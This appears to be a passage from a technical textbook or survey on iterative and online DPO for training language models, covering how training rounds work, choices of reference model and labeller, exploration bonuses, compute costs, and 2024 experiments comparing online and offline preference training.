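Offline DPO never scores answers outside its dataset, so a model can drift towards bad ones unnoticed. Iterative DPO keeps the same loss, but the current model generates new answers before each round of training. If the model has drifted towards bad answers, they turn up among these new ones, and the next set of pairs can include them as rejected answers.

### One round, step by step

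A round starts with a set of prompts. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, took 60,000 prompts from public datasets and used 20,000 in each of three rounds. Pang and colleagues used the same set of about 7,500 GSM8K problems in every round.

The current model then writes several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Suppose the prompt is "How long does a train journey take if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:15?" and the model writes four answers. A reward model could score them, or a program could check the final figure in each. The table shows what each method would output.

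| Answer | Reward-model score | Final figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: clear working | 2.1 | 95 minutes, correct |
| B: clear working with one slip | 1.4 | 105 minutes, wrong |
| C: no working | 1.3 | 95 minutes, correct |
| D: muddled working | −0.2 | 135 minutes, wrong |

Four answers make six possible pairs. Developers using a reward model often keep only the pair with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, here A over D. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their gap of 2.3 means that people would prefer A about 91% of the time. B and C are only 0.1 apart, so people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time, and a label on that pair would be little better than random. Picking the extremes gives the most reliable label if the scores are accurate, but it also tends to pick answers whose scores are badly wrong.

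With a checker, each pair contains a correct answer and an incorrect one. Pang and colleagues matched the first correct answer with the first incorrect one, the second with the second, and so on, which here would give A over B and C over D. The reward model scored B slightly above C, but the checker marks C correct and B incorrect.

Some prompts yield no useful preference pair. Dong and colleagues dropped a prompt if its best and worst answers were identical. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which applies DPO to psychological reframing, also requires a score gap of at least 0.5 and removes near-duplicates.

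When a checker labels the answers, a problem yields no pairs if every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, four attempts will all be right in 66% of cases, but 30 attempts will all be right in only 4%. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem and formed 10 pairs. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two of their four rounds, hoping to get enough mistakes from a model that now made fewer. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct list, so a problem the model never solved could still yield pairs.

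The model then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, and the trained model generates the answers for the next round. In the theoretical version of Dong and colleagues' method, each round retrains the SFT model on all the pairs collected so far. In practice, they continued from the previous round's weights, which halved the training time, and they saw no loss of performance.

Online DPO shortens each round to a single training step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled two answers from the model for each prompt in a batch, used another language model to pick the better one, and updated the model once before moving to the next batch. Winata and colleagues write the online DPO loss as the usual DPO loss, averaged over pairs sampled from the current model instead of a fixed dataset.

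The model's parameters now affect which answers appear in the loss as well as the value of the loss. When Guo and colleagues compute the gradient, they ignore the first effect and treat the two answers as fixed data. Each step of online DPO is therefore an ordinary DPO step on a newly generated pair.

### What replacing the reference model does

Before each round, a developer either keeps the SFT model as the reference or replaces it with the model that just wrote the answers. Dong et al. and Guo et al. kept the SFT model, while Pang et al. replaced the reference every round.

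The effect is easiest to see if the reward r stays fixed and every round reaches the exact optimum. As in the derivation of DPO, the first round multiplies the SFT model's probabilities, π₀(y|x), by exp(r(x, y) / β) and rescales them. If the resulting model becomes the reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After T rounds the policy is

π_T(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y) / β)

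A single round with β/T in place of β would reach the same policy. For example, suppose the SFT model gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The odds in favour of the better answer are 2.7 to 1 after one round, 7.4 to 1 after two, 20 to 1 after three, and about 22,000 to 1 after ten. If the SFT model remains the reference, the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 however many rounds follow, because every round has the same optimum.

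Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore kept the SFT model as the reference. They point out that a penalty for leaving the previous round's model limits each step but not the sum of the steps, so training in effect pursues the reward without the KL penalty. The number of rounds then controls how far the policy moves from the SFT model, as β otherwise would, and a developer who wants the policy to stay close has to stop early. *BPO* (2024) argues instead for staying close to the model that generated the data. The pairs are most informative about answers that this model is likely to give.

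Training in rounds can help even when the target distribution stays the same, because samples from a partly trained model resemble the target far more than samples from the SFT model do. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with rejection sampling, which draws answers from the SFT model and keeps each with a probability that depends on its reward, so that the kept answers follow the target distribution. If β = 0.1 and a typical answer scores 1 below the best, only about one draw in 22,000 is kept. Going through 11 intermediate distributions, each favouring high-reward answers slightly more than the last, raises the acceptance rate to about 40% at each step.

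The reward may also change between rounds, for instance because a developer retrains the reward model. If each round replaces the reference, the exponents add, giving exp((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β) after three rounds. An error in the first reward then stays in the policy unless later rounds offset it.

Real training only approximates this arithmetic, partly because of how developers label the pairs. In the train example, people would prefer D to A about 9% of the time. If the labels reflected that, the DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of 2.3. But when developers pair the best response with the worst, they always label A as preferred, so a larger margin always lowers the loss on this pair, and the margin stops growing only when training ends. Dong and colleagues made two passes over the data at a low learning rate.

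Replacing the reference with the current policy also resets every pair's margin to zero, because the two models are then identical. Every pair therefore starts with a gradient weight of 0.50. If the reference were still the older SFT model, a pair that the policy already orders correctly by a margin of 0.5 would start with a weight of 0.38, so it would influence the update less.

### Where the labels come from

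The main versions of 2023 and 2024 differ most in who or what judges the new answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) credit the name "Iterative DPO" to a 2023 paper by Jing Xu and colleagues, which used a fixed reward model. At about the same time, Xiong and colleagues developed a theory of such methods that treats them as online learning with a KL penalty. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, they reached a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

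*RLHF Workflow* turned this into a recipe that others could reproduce. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels in every round, so they trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it throughout. They also trained a model that compares two answers at a time, which was more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4% on a test set for reward models). They still ranked answers with the reward model, because eight answers need eight scores, while comparing every pair would take 28 judgements. Using scores also made it easier to subtract a penalty for length, which they tried after iterative training made the answers much longer.

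On the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, their SFT model scored 10.2%, offline DPO 22.5% and iterative DPO 31.3%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge held steady or rose slightly. Dong and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such benchmarks. They could raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8%, but performance on academic tests then dropped significantly, so they chose the final model by having people read answers to randomly chosen prompts.

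As Meta's Llama 2 team had warned, a reward model trained on old answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Guo and colleagues avoided training one by prompting a large language model, PaLM 2-L, to choose between the two answers. They showed it each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. They trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, with online and offline DPO and asked human raters to compare the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8%. On helpfulness it won 59% and lost 20%, and on harmlessness it won 60% and lost 4%. When raters compared summaries from online DPO, offline DPO and two kinds of RLHF, they chose online DPO 58% of the time.

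In these tests, offline DPO learned from human labels and online DPO from a model's labels, so the methods differed in labeller as well as in the age of the answers. Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO, as scored by an automatic judge, rose with the size of the labelling model, from 36% with PaLM 2-XS to 47% with PaLM 2-S and 82% with PaLM 2-L.

A prompted judge's preferences are easy to change by editing its prompt. Guo and colleagues asked theirs to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short", and the average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human raters' quality scores dropped from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still just above the SFT model's 3.19. Making the same change to a reward model would have required new labels and retraining.

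Yuan and colleagues had the model grade its own answers instead of using a separate judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one out of 5, three times over. The researchers paired the answer that had the highest average grade with the one that had the lowest, and discarded ties. Two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, without the length correction, from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its grades also agreed more closely with human rankings, so each round's labels could improve along with the answers. Guo and colleagues note the drawback that the judge can never be larger than the model being trained.

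Self-rewarding did little for mathematics and logic, where a model may fail to detect its own errors. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge individual reasoning steps. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer, and the reference is replaced every round. With β = 1, an exactly fitted round squares the odds between two answers, so 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4 and then 81 to 16. This simplified loop therefore makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps if those answers are usually right, but it has no way to detect when they are wrong.

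Automatic answer checking solves this problem for tasks with a known result. Pang and colleagues combined it with the likelihood term described in the previous section. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the term helps because plain DPO can teach a model to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning without teaching it to produce correct reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% in the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the next three. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached only 65.2%, possibly because it also made the incorrect solutions more likely.

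Pang and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds helped only by adding data. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. But the second round also used a new reference model, which in the ideal case works like halving β, so a lower effective β could explain the gain. Their tuning of the first round counts against this, because they tried half their chosen β and preferred the larger value.

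### When the model's own samples explore too little

Only answers that the model writes get labelled, so training can miss a good answer that the model rarely writes. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a reward 1 higher than the usual answers, and the SFT model writes it once in 100,000 attempts. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e^20, or about 485 million, and so gives it almost every time. But a batch of eight samples from the SFT model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it, and comparisons among the usual answers do not directly train the model to write it more often.

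Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved a version of this for one prompt with two possible answers. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model with which online DPO, collecting one pair per round, has a fixed chance of staying clearly short of the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO.

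Dong, Guo, Yuan, Pang and their colleagues all used β = 0.1, which is outside the theorem's range. The theorem therefore describes what could happen if developers loosened the penalty to let models find unusual answers, and it isn't evidence that those runs explored too little.

Developers already have rough ways to widen the search. Dong and colleagues sampled half of each prompt's answers at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, and also regarded pairing the best answer with the worst as a form of exploration. In Xiong and colleagues' theory, one answer in each pair comes from a second model designed to produce answers whose reward is uncertain. Nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so in practice the second model is a variant of the first, such as an earlier checkpoint.

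Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. It takes one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from the reference model. It also adds a term to the loss:

α · Σ log π(ỹ|x)

The sum runs over the answers ỹ that the reference model has generated so far, and α sets the term's strength. Because training minimises the loss, the term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely and leaves more probability for other answers.

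The reasoning behind this term uses the DPO identity from the first section, where β log(π_best/π_ref) equals the reward minus β log Z. β log Z is also the highest value of reward minus penalty that any policy can reach on that prompt. If the comparisons have settled how good a reference answer is, a policy that gives this answer a lower probability implies a higher β log Z, meaning that better answers exist elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the term favours the most optimistic one, which implies the highest β log Z. The model then samples the answers it was optimistic about, and if they aren't better, they lose their comparisons and the next update corrects the mistake.

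The previous section compared two policies with the same DPO loss, one of which gave an unseen answer 79% of the time. XPO's term favours that policy. In offline DPO this would be a fault, because training would end without anyone checking the unseen answer. In a loop, the model would soon generate that answer, and feedback would show how good it is. Pang and colleagues' likelihood term instead favours answers already known to be good.

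Xie and colleagues tested XPO in Dong and colleagues' set-up, with two answers per prompt instead of eight. After three rounds, it scored 29.4% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for iterative DPO without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, XPO scored 27.2% against 24.9%. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift such win rates by 3 or 4 points, so these gains could be noise. The theoretical case for the bonus is much stronger than this evidence. Two papers posted just before theirs, by Shicong Cen and colleagues and by Shenao Zhang and colleagues, proposed similar bonuses and also reported benefits.

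### What a round costs

| Method | Models in memory during training | New answers | Labels for new answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | Policy and reference | None | None |
| Iterative DPO | Policy and reference | In bulk, before each round | In bulk, before each round |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference, and a judge or reward model | At every step | At every step |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model and value model | For every batch | For every batch |

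Iterative DPO also uses a reward model or judge, but scoring can finish before training starts, so training needs no more memory than in offline DPO. Online DPO needs the judge throughout training, though the judge can run on separate machines. Neither method needs PPO's value model.

Neither iterative nor online DPO necessarily generates less text than PPO. Dong and colleagues' recipe generates eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, or 160,000 answers per round, and discards three-quarters of them because it pairs only the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Meta's PPO runs for Llama 2 generated roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers in total, and PPO trains on all of them. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before online DPO visibly changed a model's behaviour. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that online DPO took significantly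 longer to train than its own method, DAR.

The compute needed for labelling depends on the judge. A checker needs almost none, and even a small reward model can be useful. Dong and colleagues cite a Snorkel AI model that reached 26.4% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 with labels from a 0.4-billion-parameter model. A large language model needs more compute, particularly if it judges every pair twice, as Guo and colleagues' did. *G-Core* (2025) notes that a judge can become more accurate by reasoning before it gives a score, but it then has to generate more text.

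Iterative DPO is more efficient mainly because it separates generation from training. A developer can write all the answers for a round with software built for fast generation, then shut it down and start training. This avoids the slow generation that Meta's engineers had to work around with PPO. The two stages can also use different hardware. Pang and colleagues generated their solutions on eight 32 GB V100 GPUs and trained on 64 newer 80 GB A100s.

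## Experiments on why fresh samples help, 2024

In most comparisons published in 2024, online methods beat offline ones even though they have no obvious advantage in information, and several groups tried to find out why. In RLHF, a reward model learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, and offline DPO can train on the same pairs. When the policy generates a new answer during online training, no person judges it. The reward model estimates a score from what it learned on the old pairs. In an Atari game, by contrast, an agent that tries a new move receives the actual reward from the game.

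### One loss, two sources of answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran the most controlled of these comparisons, at Google DeepMind. They used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO uses the same log-ratios as DPO but penalises the squared distance of their difference from a target:

(log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β))²

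At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and a difference above 5 raises the loss, whereas the DPO loss always falls as the margin grows. The researchers expected their findings to carry over to DPO because the two losses had given similar results in earlier work.

To compare any two answers, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons. It takes two answers together and predicts which one people would prefer, and the researchers treated its predictions as the truth. They used it to relabel the pairs in four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots.

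For offline training, they ran IPO on the relabelled pairs with a 770-million-parameter policy. For online training, they first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then used it to label new pairs sampled from the policy at every step. The offline policy therefore had more accurate labels, since the fitted preference model made mistakes. Its training data was also close to its own output, because every policy started from an SFT model that had learned to imitate both answers in each pair.

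Tang and colleagues then used the golden model to compare each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy. They compared the policies' win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Over-optimisation can lower a policy's win rate late in training, so a comparison at one arbitrary moment could mislead.

At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. However, earlier work had already tuned that configuration extensively on summarisation.

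### The same answers in a different order

One possible explanation is coverage. An online policy changes as it trains, so over a whole run it may produce a wider range of answers than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues tested this by training an offline learner on all the labelled pairs generated during the online run.

If the offline learner receives these pairs in their original order, it takes the same steps as the online run and ends up with practically the same policy. In experiments, this held only when the data matched very closely. Losing one or two batches was enough to make the two learning curves diverge.

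They then shuffled the pairs, keeping the prompts, answers and labels the same. On Chatbot Arena, the offline learner nearly matched the online policy. On the other datasets, it did little better than ordinary offline training and fell well short of the online policy, so coverage alone could not explain the gap.

The timing of each answer seems to matter. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that samples can be slightly out of date, but more shuffling lowered performance. In a shuffled run, the first batch may contain answers that the online policy wrote only near the end of its training, and that the SFT model would hardly ever write. A late batch may contain early answers that the policy no longer gives.

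### Better answers in the dataset

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because its datasets contained too many mediocre answers. They took the online policy after 4,000 training steps, when its win rate was very high, and used it to generate both answers in every pair, which the golden model then labelled. Offline training on this dataset improved the SFT model only slightly, and the resulting policy was far worse than the one that had generated the data.

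In theory, IPO should have produced a policy better than the one that wrote the answers, but the theory assumes that the dataset covers every possible answer. This dataset covered only the narrow range that the strong policy wrote. Its pairs showed which of two strong answers was better, but would rarely have shown that either was better than the SFT model's usual answers.

This result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model. Their formula for the DPO optimum may reconcile the two. Under that formula, the policy shifts towards answers that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. If the same strong policy writes both the chosen and the rejected answers, most answers appear about equally often as each, so the policy shifts little towards any of them.

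The researchers also paired answers from different stages of training. Offline training worked better when the SFT model had written at least one answer in each pair than when both came from later policies. Pairing answers from the policies at steps 800 and 4,000 widened the quality gap between the two answers, but the wider gap did not help by itself. Of the properties they tested, closeness to the SFT model helped most, and it makes a dataset on-policy at the start of training.

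### Ranking answers and writing them

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also act as a classifier, by predicting that people will prefer whichever answer has the higher log-ratio. One possible explanation for the benefit of fresh samples is that a separate preference model classifies more accurately and so gives the online policy better guidance. The experiments supported the first part of this explanation. The small preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. The preference models were also more accurate than the policies on answers generated during the online run, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

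The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though their accuracy in classifying the original pairs stayed below 50% while the offline policies reached 60% to 70%. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Tang and colleagues concluded that making an offline policy a better classifier was unlikely to improve its answers much.

Policy A in the earlier three-answer example shows how this can happen. It ranked the pair correctly but usually gave an answer that nobody had compared with another. Tang and colleagues' offline policies showed a similar pattern. The probability of the chosen answers fell under every method, and it fell most under offline training.

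Once an online policy learns to prefer one of its current answers to another, its output changes and the next batch contains different answers. It therefore gets little practice at ranking any fixed set of pairs, but each update acts on answers it is likely to give. Even the online policies could not rank pairs of their own answers significantly better than chance, which suggests they were far from the theoretical optimum.

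### Imitation and larger models

Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair, to test whether losses that lower the probability of rejected answers caused offline training's weaker results. Online training still performed better, except on Chatbot Arena, where the two were about level. But an offline learner trained with this loss on the shuffled online data roughly matched the online policy, so coverage could explain most of the gap for imitation. Out-of-order samples hurt performance mainly when the loss also lowered the probability of rejected answers.

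Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training, but only slowly. The researchers increased the policy's size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters while keeping the same small preference model. On two of the three tasks they report, the offline learner with shuffled data caught up much faster than the ordinary offline learner. For large models, the order of the samples may therefore matter less and their coverage more. To save computation, the researchers used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies, so the differences may not be due to size alone.

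### When fresh samples matter most

PPO samples from the current policy and makes answers with below-average scores less likely. Common methods combine these two properties in different ways. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined them separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*.

| Source of answers | Makes good answers more likely | Also makes bad answers less likely |
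| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed dataset | Imitation of the chosen answers | Offline DPO |
| Current policy | Imitation of its best new answers | PPO and online DPO |

The researchers tested the methods on artificial writing tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. In one task, shorter answers were always better, so the reference model seldom wrote the best ones. In another, the best length was the average length in the dataset, so good answers were already common. A third also rewarded short answers, but the researchers truncated most of the answers in the preference data, so the data differed from the reference model's output. The policies that sampled new answers learned from a reward model fitted to the preference pairs, but the researchers could still measure the true reward.

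Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were by running PPO with 64 answers per update but sampling between 64 and 256 answers at a time. Sampling 64 gave every update new answers, while sampling 256 meant that the last of the four updates used answers from a model three updates old. When short answers were best, fresher samples led to faster learning and a higher true reward, and freshness affected PPO's speed most when the preference data was also skewed. Freshness made almost no difference when the best answers had average length.

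Fresher samples also led to higher scores on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, when a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with two other online methods. The scores came from a reward model used in place of human judges.

Using each sample more than once was less harmful than using old samples. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because its clipping removes updates that have moved too far from the sampling policy. Imitation, which has no such protection, improved with two passes but got worse with too many.

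Lowering the probability of bad answers also helped without any new samples. Offline DPO clearly beat imitating the chosen answers when short answers were best, but the two performed similarly when average-length answers were best. DPO also did better on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, where the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Online DPO combines both properties and did best on the two tasks that rewarded short answers. The table gives the average length of the final answers, where 0 is ideal, and the training time on one GPU.

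| Method | Shorter is better | Time | The same, with skewed data | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 1.3 hours | 11.8 | 0.12 hours |
| PPO | 20.5 | 4.84 hours | 15.8 | 7.26 hours |
| Online imitation | 65.5 | 15.5 hours | 15.8 | 15.5 hours |
| Online DPO | 1.0 | 0.4 hours | 0.0 | 0.4 hours |

On the first task, offline DPO matched online DPO and beat PPO, so PPO's fresh samples did not make up for its less effective loss. With skewed data, offline DPO stopped improving early and its results varied widely, while online DPO reached the optimum. An empty answer would get a perfect score on these tasks, so the table shows how well each method moves a model towards unusual answers rather than how well the model writes. Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO will not always beat PPO.

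Tajwar and colleagues' findings suggest that offline training is enough when the reference model already gives good answers often and the dataset covers them. They interpret other work from 2024 in the same way, including Archit Sharma and colleagues' finding that different training methods performed similarly when the answers in the data already matched the judge's preferences. A developer cannot always tell in advance whether these conditions hold, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that real preference data is usually the harder case, because labellers tend to prefer longer answers than the reference model typically writes.

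### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

In addition to the work on DPO's theory and safety training described earlier, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue and competitive programming. These tests changed both the loss and the source of the answers, so they compare whole methods and don't isolate the effect of fresh samples.

The dialogue experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scored with a reward model not used in training. The programming experiments used the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The APPS benchmark has three levels of difficulty, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs passes its tests. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, runs them on the public tests and submits ten.

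| Method | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 36 times and iterative DPO's 28 times, with 36 ties, so PPO's lead could be chance. Human judges preferred PPO's answers in 38% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 33%. PPO's lead over offline DPO was clearer, with 45% wins and 29% losses.

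The gap was much wider in programming. A model trained with offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems after one pass through the data. On APPS, models trained with iterative DPO on their own programs still scored below the SFT model at all three sizes tested (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters). Faulty labels are an unlikely cause, because programs were labelled by whether they passed real test cases.

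The choice of pairs may be one cause. For many APPS problems, none of the model's five programs was correct, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. These pairs were partly off-policy, and the two programs may have differed in style as well as correctness. PPO didn't need correct programs from elsewhere because it scored the model's own programs, giving a reward of 10 to those that passed every test and 0 to the rest.

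Pang and colleagues' gains on grade-school mathematics showed that iterative DPO can work on problems with checkable answers. They sampled 30 solutions per problem and added a likelihood term to the loss. Xu and colleagues did neither, so the CodeContests scores are weak evidence that DPO cannot learn to program.

Another test by Xu and colleagues gives better evidence about distribution shift. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS from two starting points. When they first fine-tuned the model on programs like those in the data, it solved 12.8% of the problems after DPO and 15.1% after PPO. When they skipped that fine-tuning, so that the model began far from the dataset, it solved 0.24% after DPO and 13.8% after PPO.

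### How tuning changed PPO's results

Earlier researchers had often found PPO weaker than DPO on academic benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues suspected that poor implementations were the cause. They started with a simple version of PPO that updated on batches of 64 answers, then added three changes one after another.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | CodeContests, any of 1,000 programs correct |
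| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Simple PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The simple version more than halved the model's score on introductory APPS problems. Advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard range, restored most of the lost score. The model still scored slightly lower than before training until the researchers also used larger batches. Their default batch size was 512 answers. Large batches probably matter more for programming because correct programs are rare, so a small batch may contain few or none and give the policy little to learn from.

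The last change slowly moved the reference model towards the policy, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Replacing the reference between rounds of iterative DPO has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues reasoned that on hard problems a fixed reference can keep the policy too close to where it started.

In dialogue, even the simple version of PPO achieved most of the gain, so a researcher who tuned PPO on dialogue might never notice that the same settings would damage a programming model. This damage occurred even though every version in the table sampled from the current policy. At 7 billion parameters, even the fully tuned version solved slightly fewer introductory problems than the SFT model (29.4% versus 30.0%).

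### The algorithm compared with the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington studied how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with other decisions. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, and tested it on 11 benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same labelled pairs they used for DPO.

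| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Changing the dataset made a much larger difference. Across 14 datasets, average scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The SFT model scored 56.8 before preference training, so DPO on a poorly chosen dataset could make it worse.

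The average also combines gains and losses on different skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 higher on safety, but almost all of this difference came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO damaged safety badly and PPO damaged it less. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than one point. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the reasoning gain.

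UltraFeedback did best with both algorithms, even though other models had written its answers, so off-policy data can be very useful when the labels are good and the prompts varied. Ivison and colleagues also trained with DPO on answers from strong, middling and weak models separately, and the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. GPT-4's choice of the better answer seems to have mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers. They did not test pairs sampled from Tülu 2 itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether on-policy pairs would have done better.

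Ivison and colleagues found that better reward models did little to improve PPO, though they should help if online training works because a reward model can guide the policy on new answers. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the gain from picking the best of 16 SFT-model answers from 5.8 points to 10.3 on tests with long answers. But PPO's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the improvement on GSM8K. Training the smaller reward model on more preference data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it got slightly worse.

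PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has written or compared answers. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the model's accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. This is one way online training adds information, since the prompts determine what kind of problem the model practises. A wider mixture of mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the overall average, and with a Llama 3 model the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9.

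The earlier result otherwise held for that Llama 3 model. Its average score was 64.1 with DPO and 64.9 with PPO using a reward model of the same size. One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better, but PPO's reported average is higher.

### Judges, tuning and cost

The models in these experiments were small even by 2024 standards. Tang and colleagues did most of their work with a 770-million-parameter model from the older T5 family, and Tajwar and colleagues used only a 1.4-billion-parameter model to test fresh samples on general instructions. The largest policy in any of the studies had 34 billion parameters. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the online advantage shrank as models got larger, so results from small models may overstate it for larger ones.

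Most of the scores also came from other models. Tang and colleagues' golden model both labelled the offline data and judged the final answers, so a policy could score well by matching that model's preferences even if people would not prefer its answers. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4 and human judges agreed on only about 60% of comparisons. The coding scores are more trustworthy because programs either pass their tests or fail, but the methods received very unequal amounts of training on code. Xu and colleagues gave DPO one pass through the data, because it was already making the model worse, and gave PPO up to 16, choosing the version that did best on a separate set of problems.

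None of the main comparisons gave the methods equal computing budgets, so two policies at the same KL divergence may have taken very different amounts of compute to train. Ivison and colleagues say that PPO needed significantly more compute than DPO but did not measure the difference. A developer might do better to spend that money on better labels, because the dataset mattered much more than the algorithm in their results. The timings from Tajwar and colleagues suggest that online training can sometimes take less compute, but only for very short answers on artificial tasks.

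Such costs also limit how often researchers can repeat an experiment, so a difference of one or two points is hard to interpret. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared offline preference algorithms first on simulated robots, where the true reward is known and training takes little compute. Many of the algorithms failed in different ways when the data was noisy or mixed good and bad examples, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another.

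## Competing explanations of the gap between offline and online training

In the 2024 experiments, online training usually beat offline training even when both started from the same human comparisons and no human judged the new answers. Researchers have since proposed three main explanations, based on which answers the data covers, how much easier it is to judge an answer than to write one, and the use of a separate preference model.

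### Why a reward model adds no information

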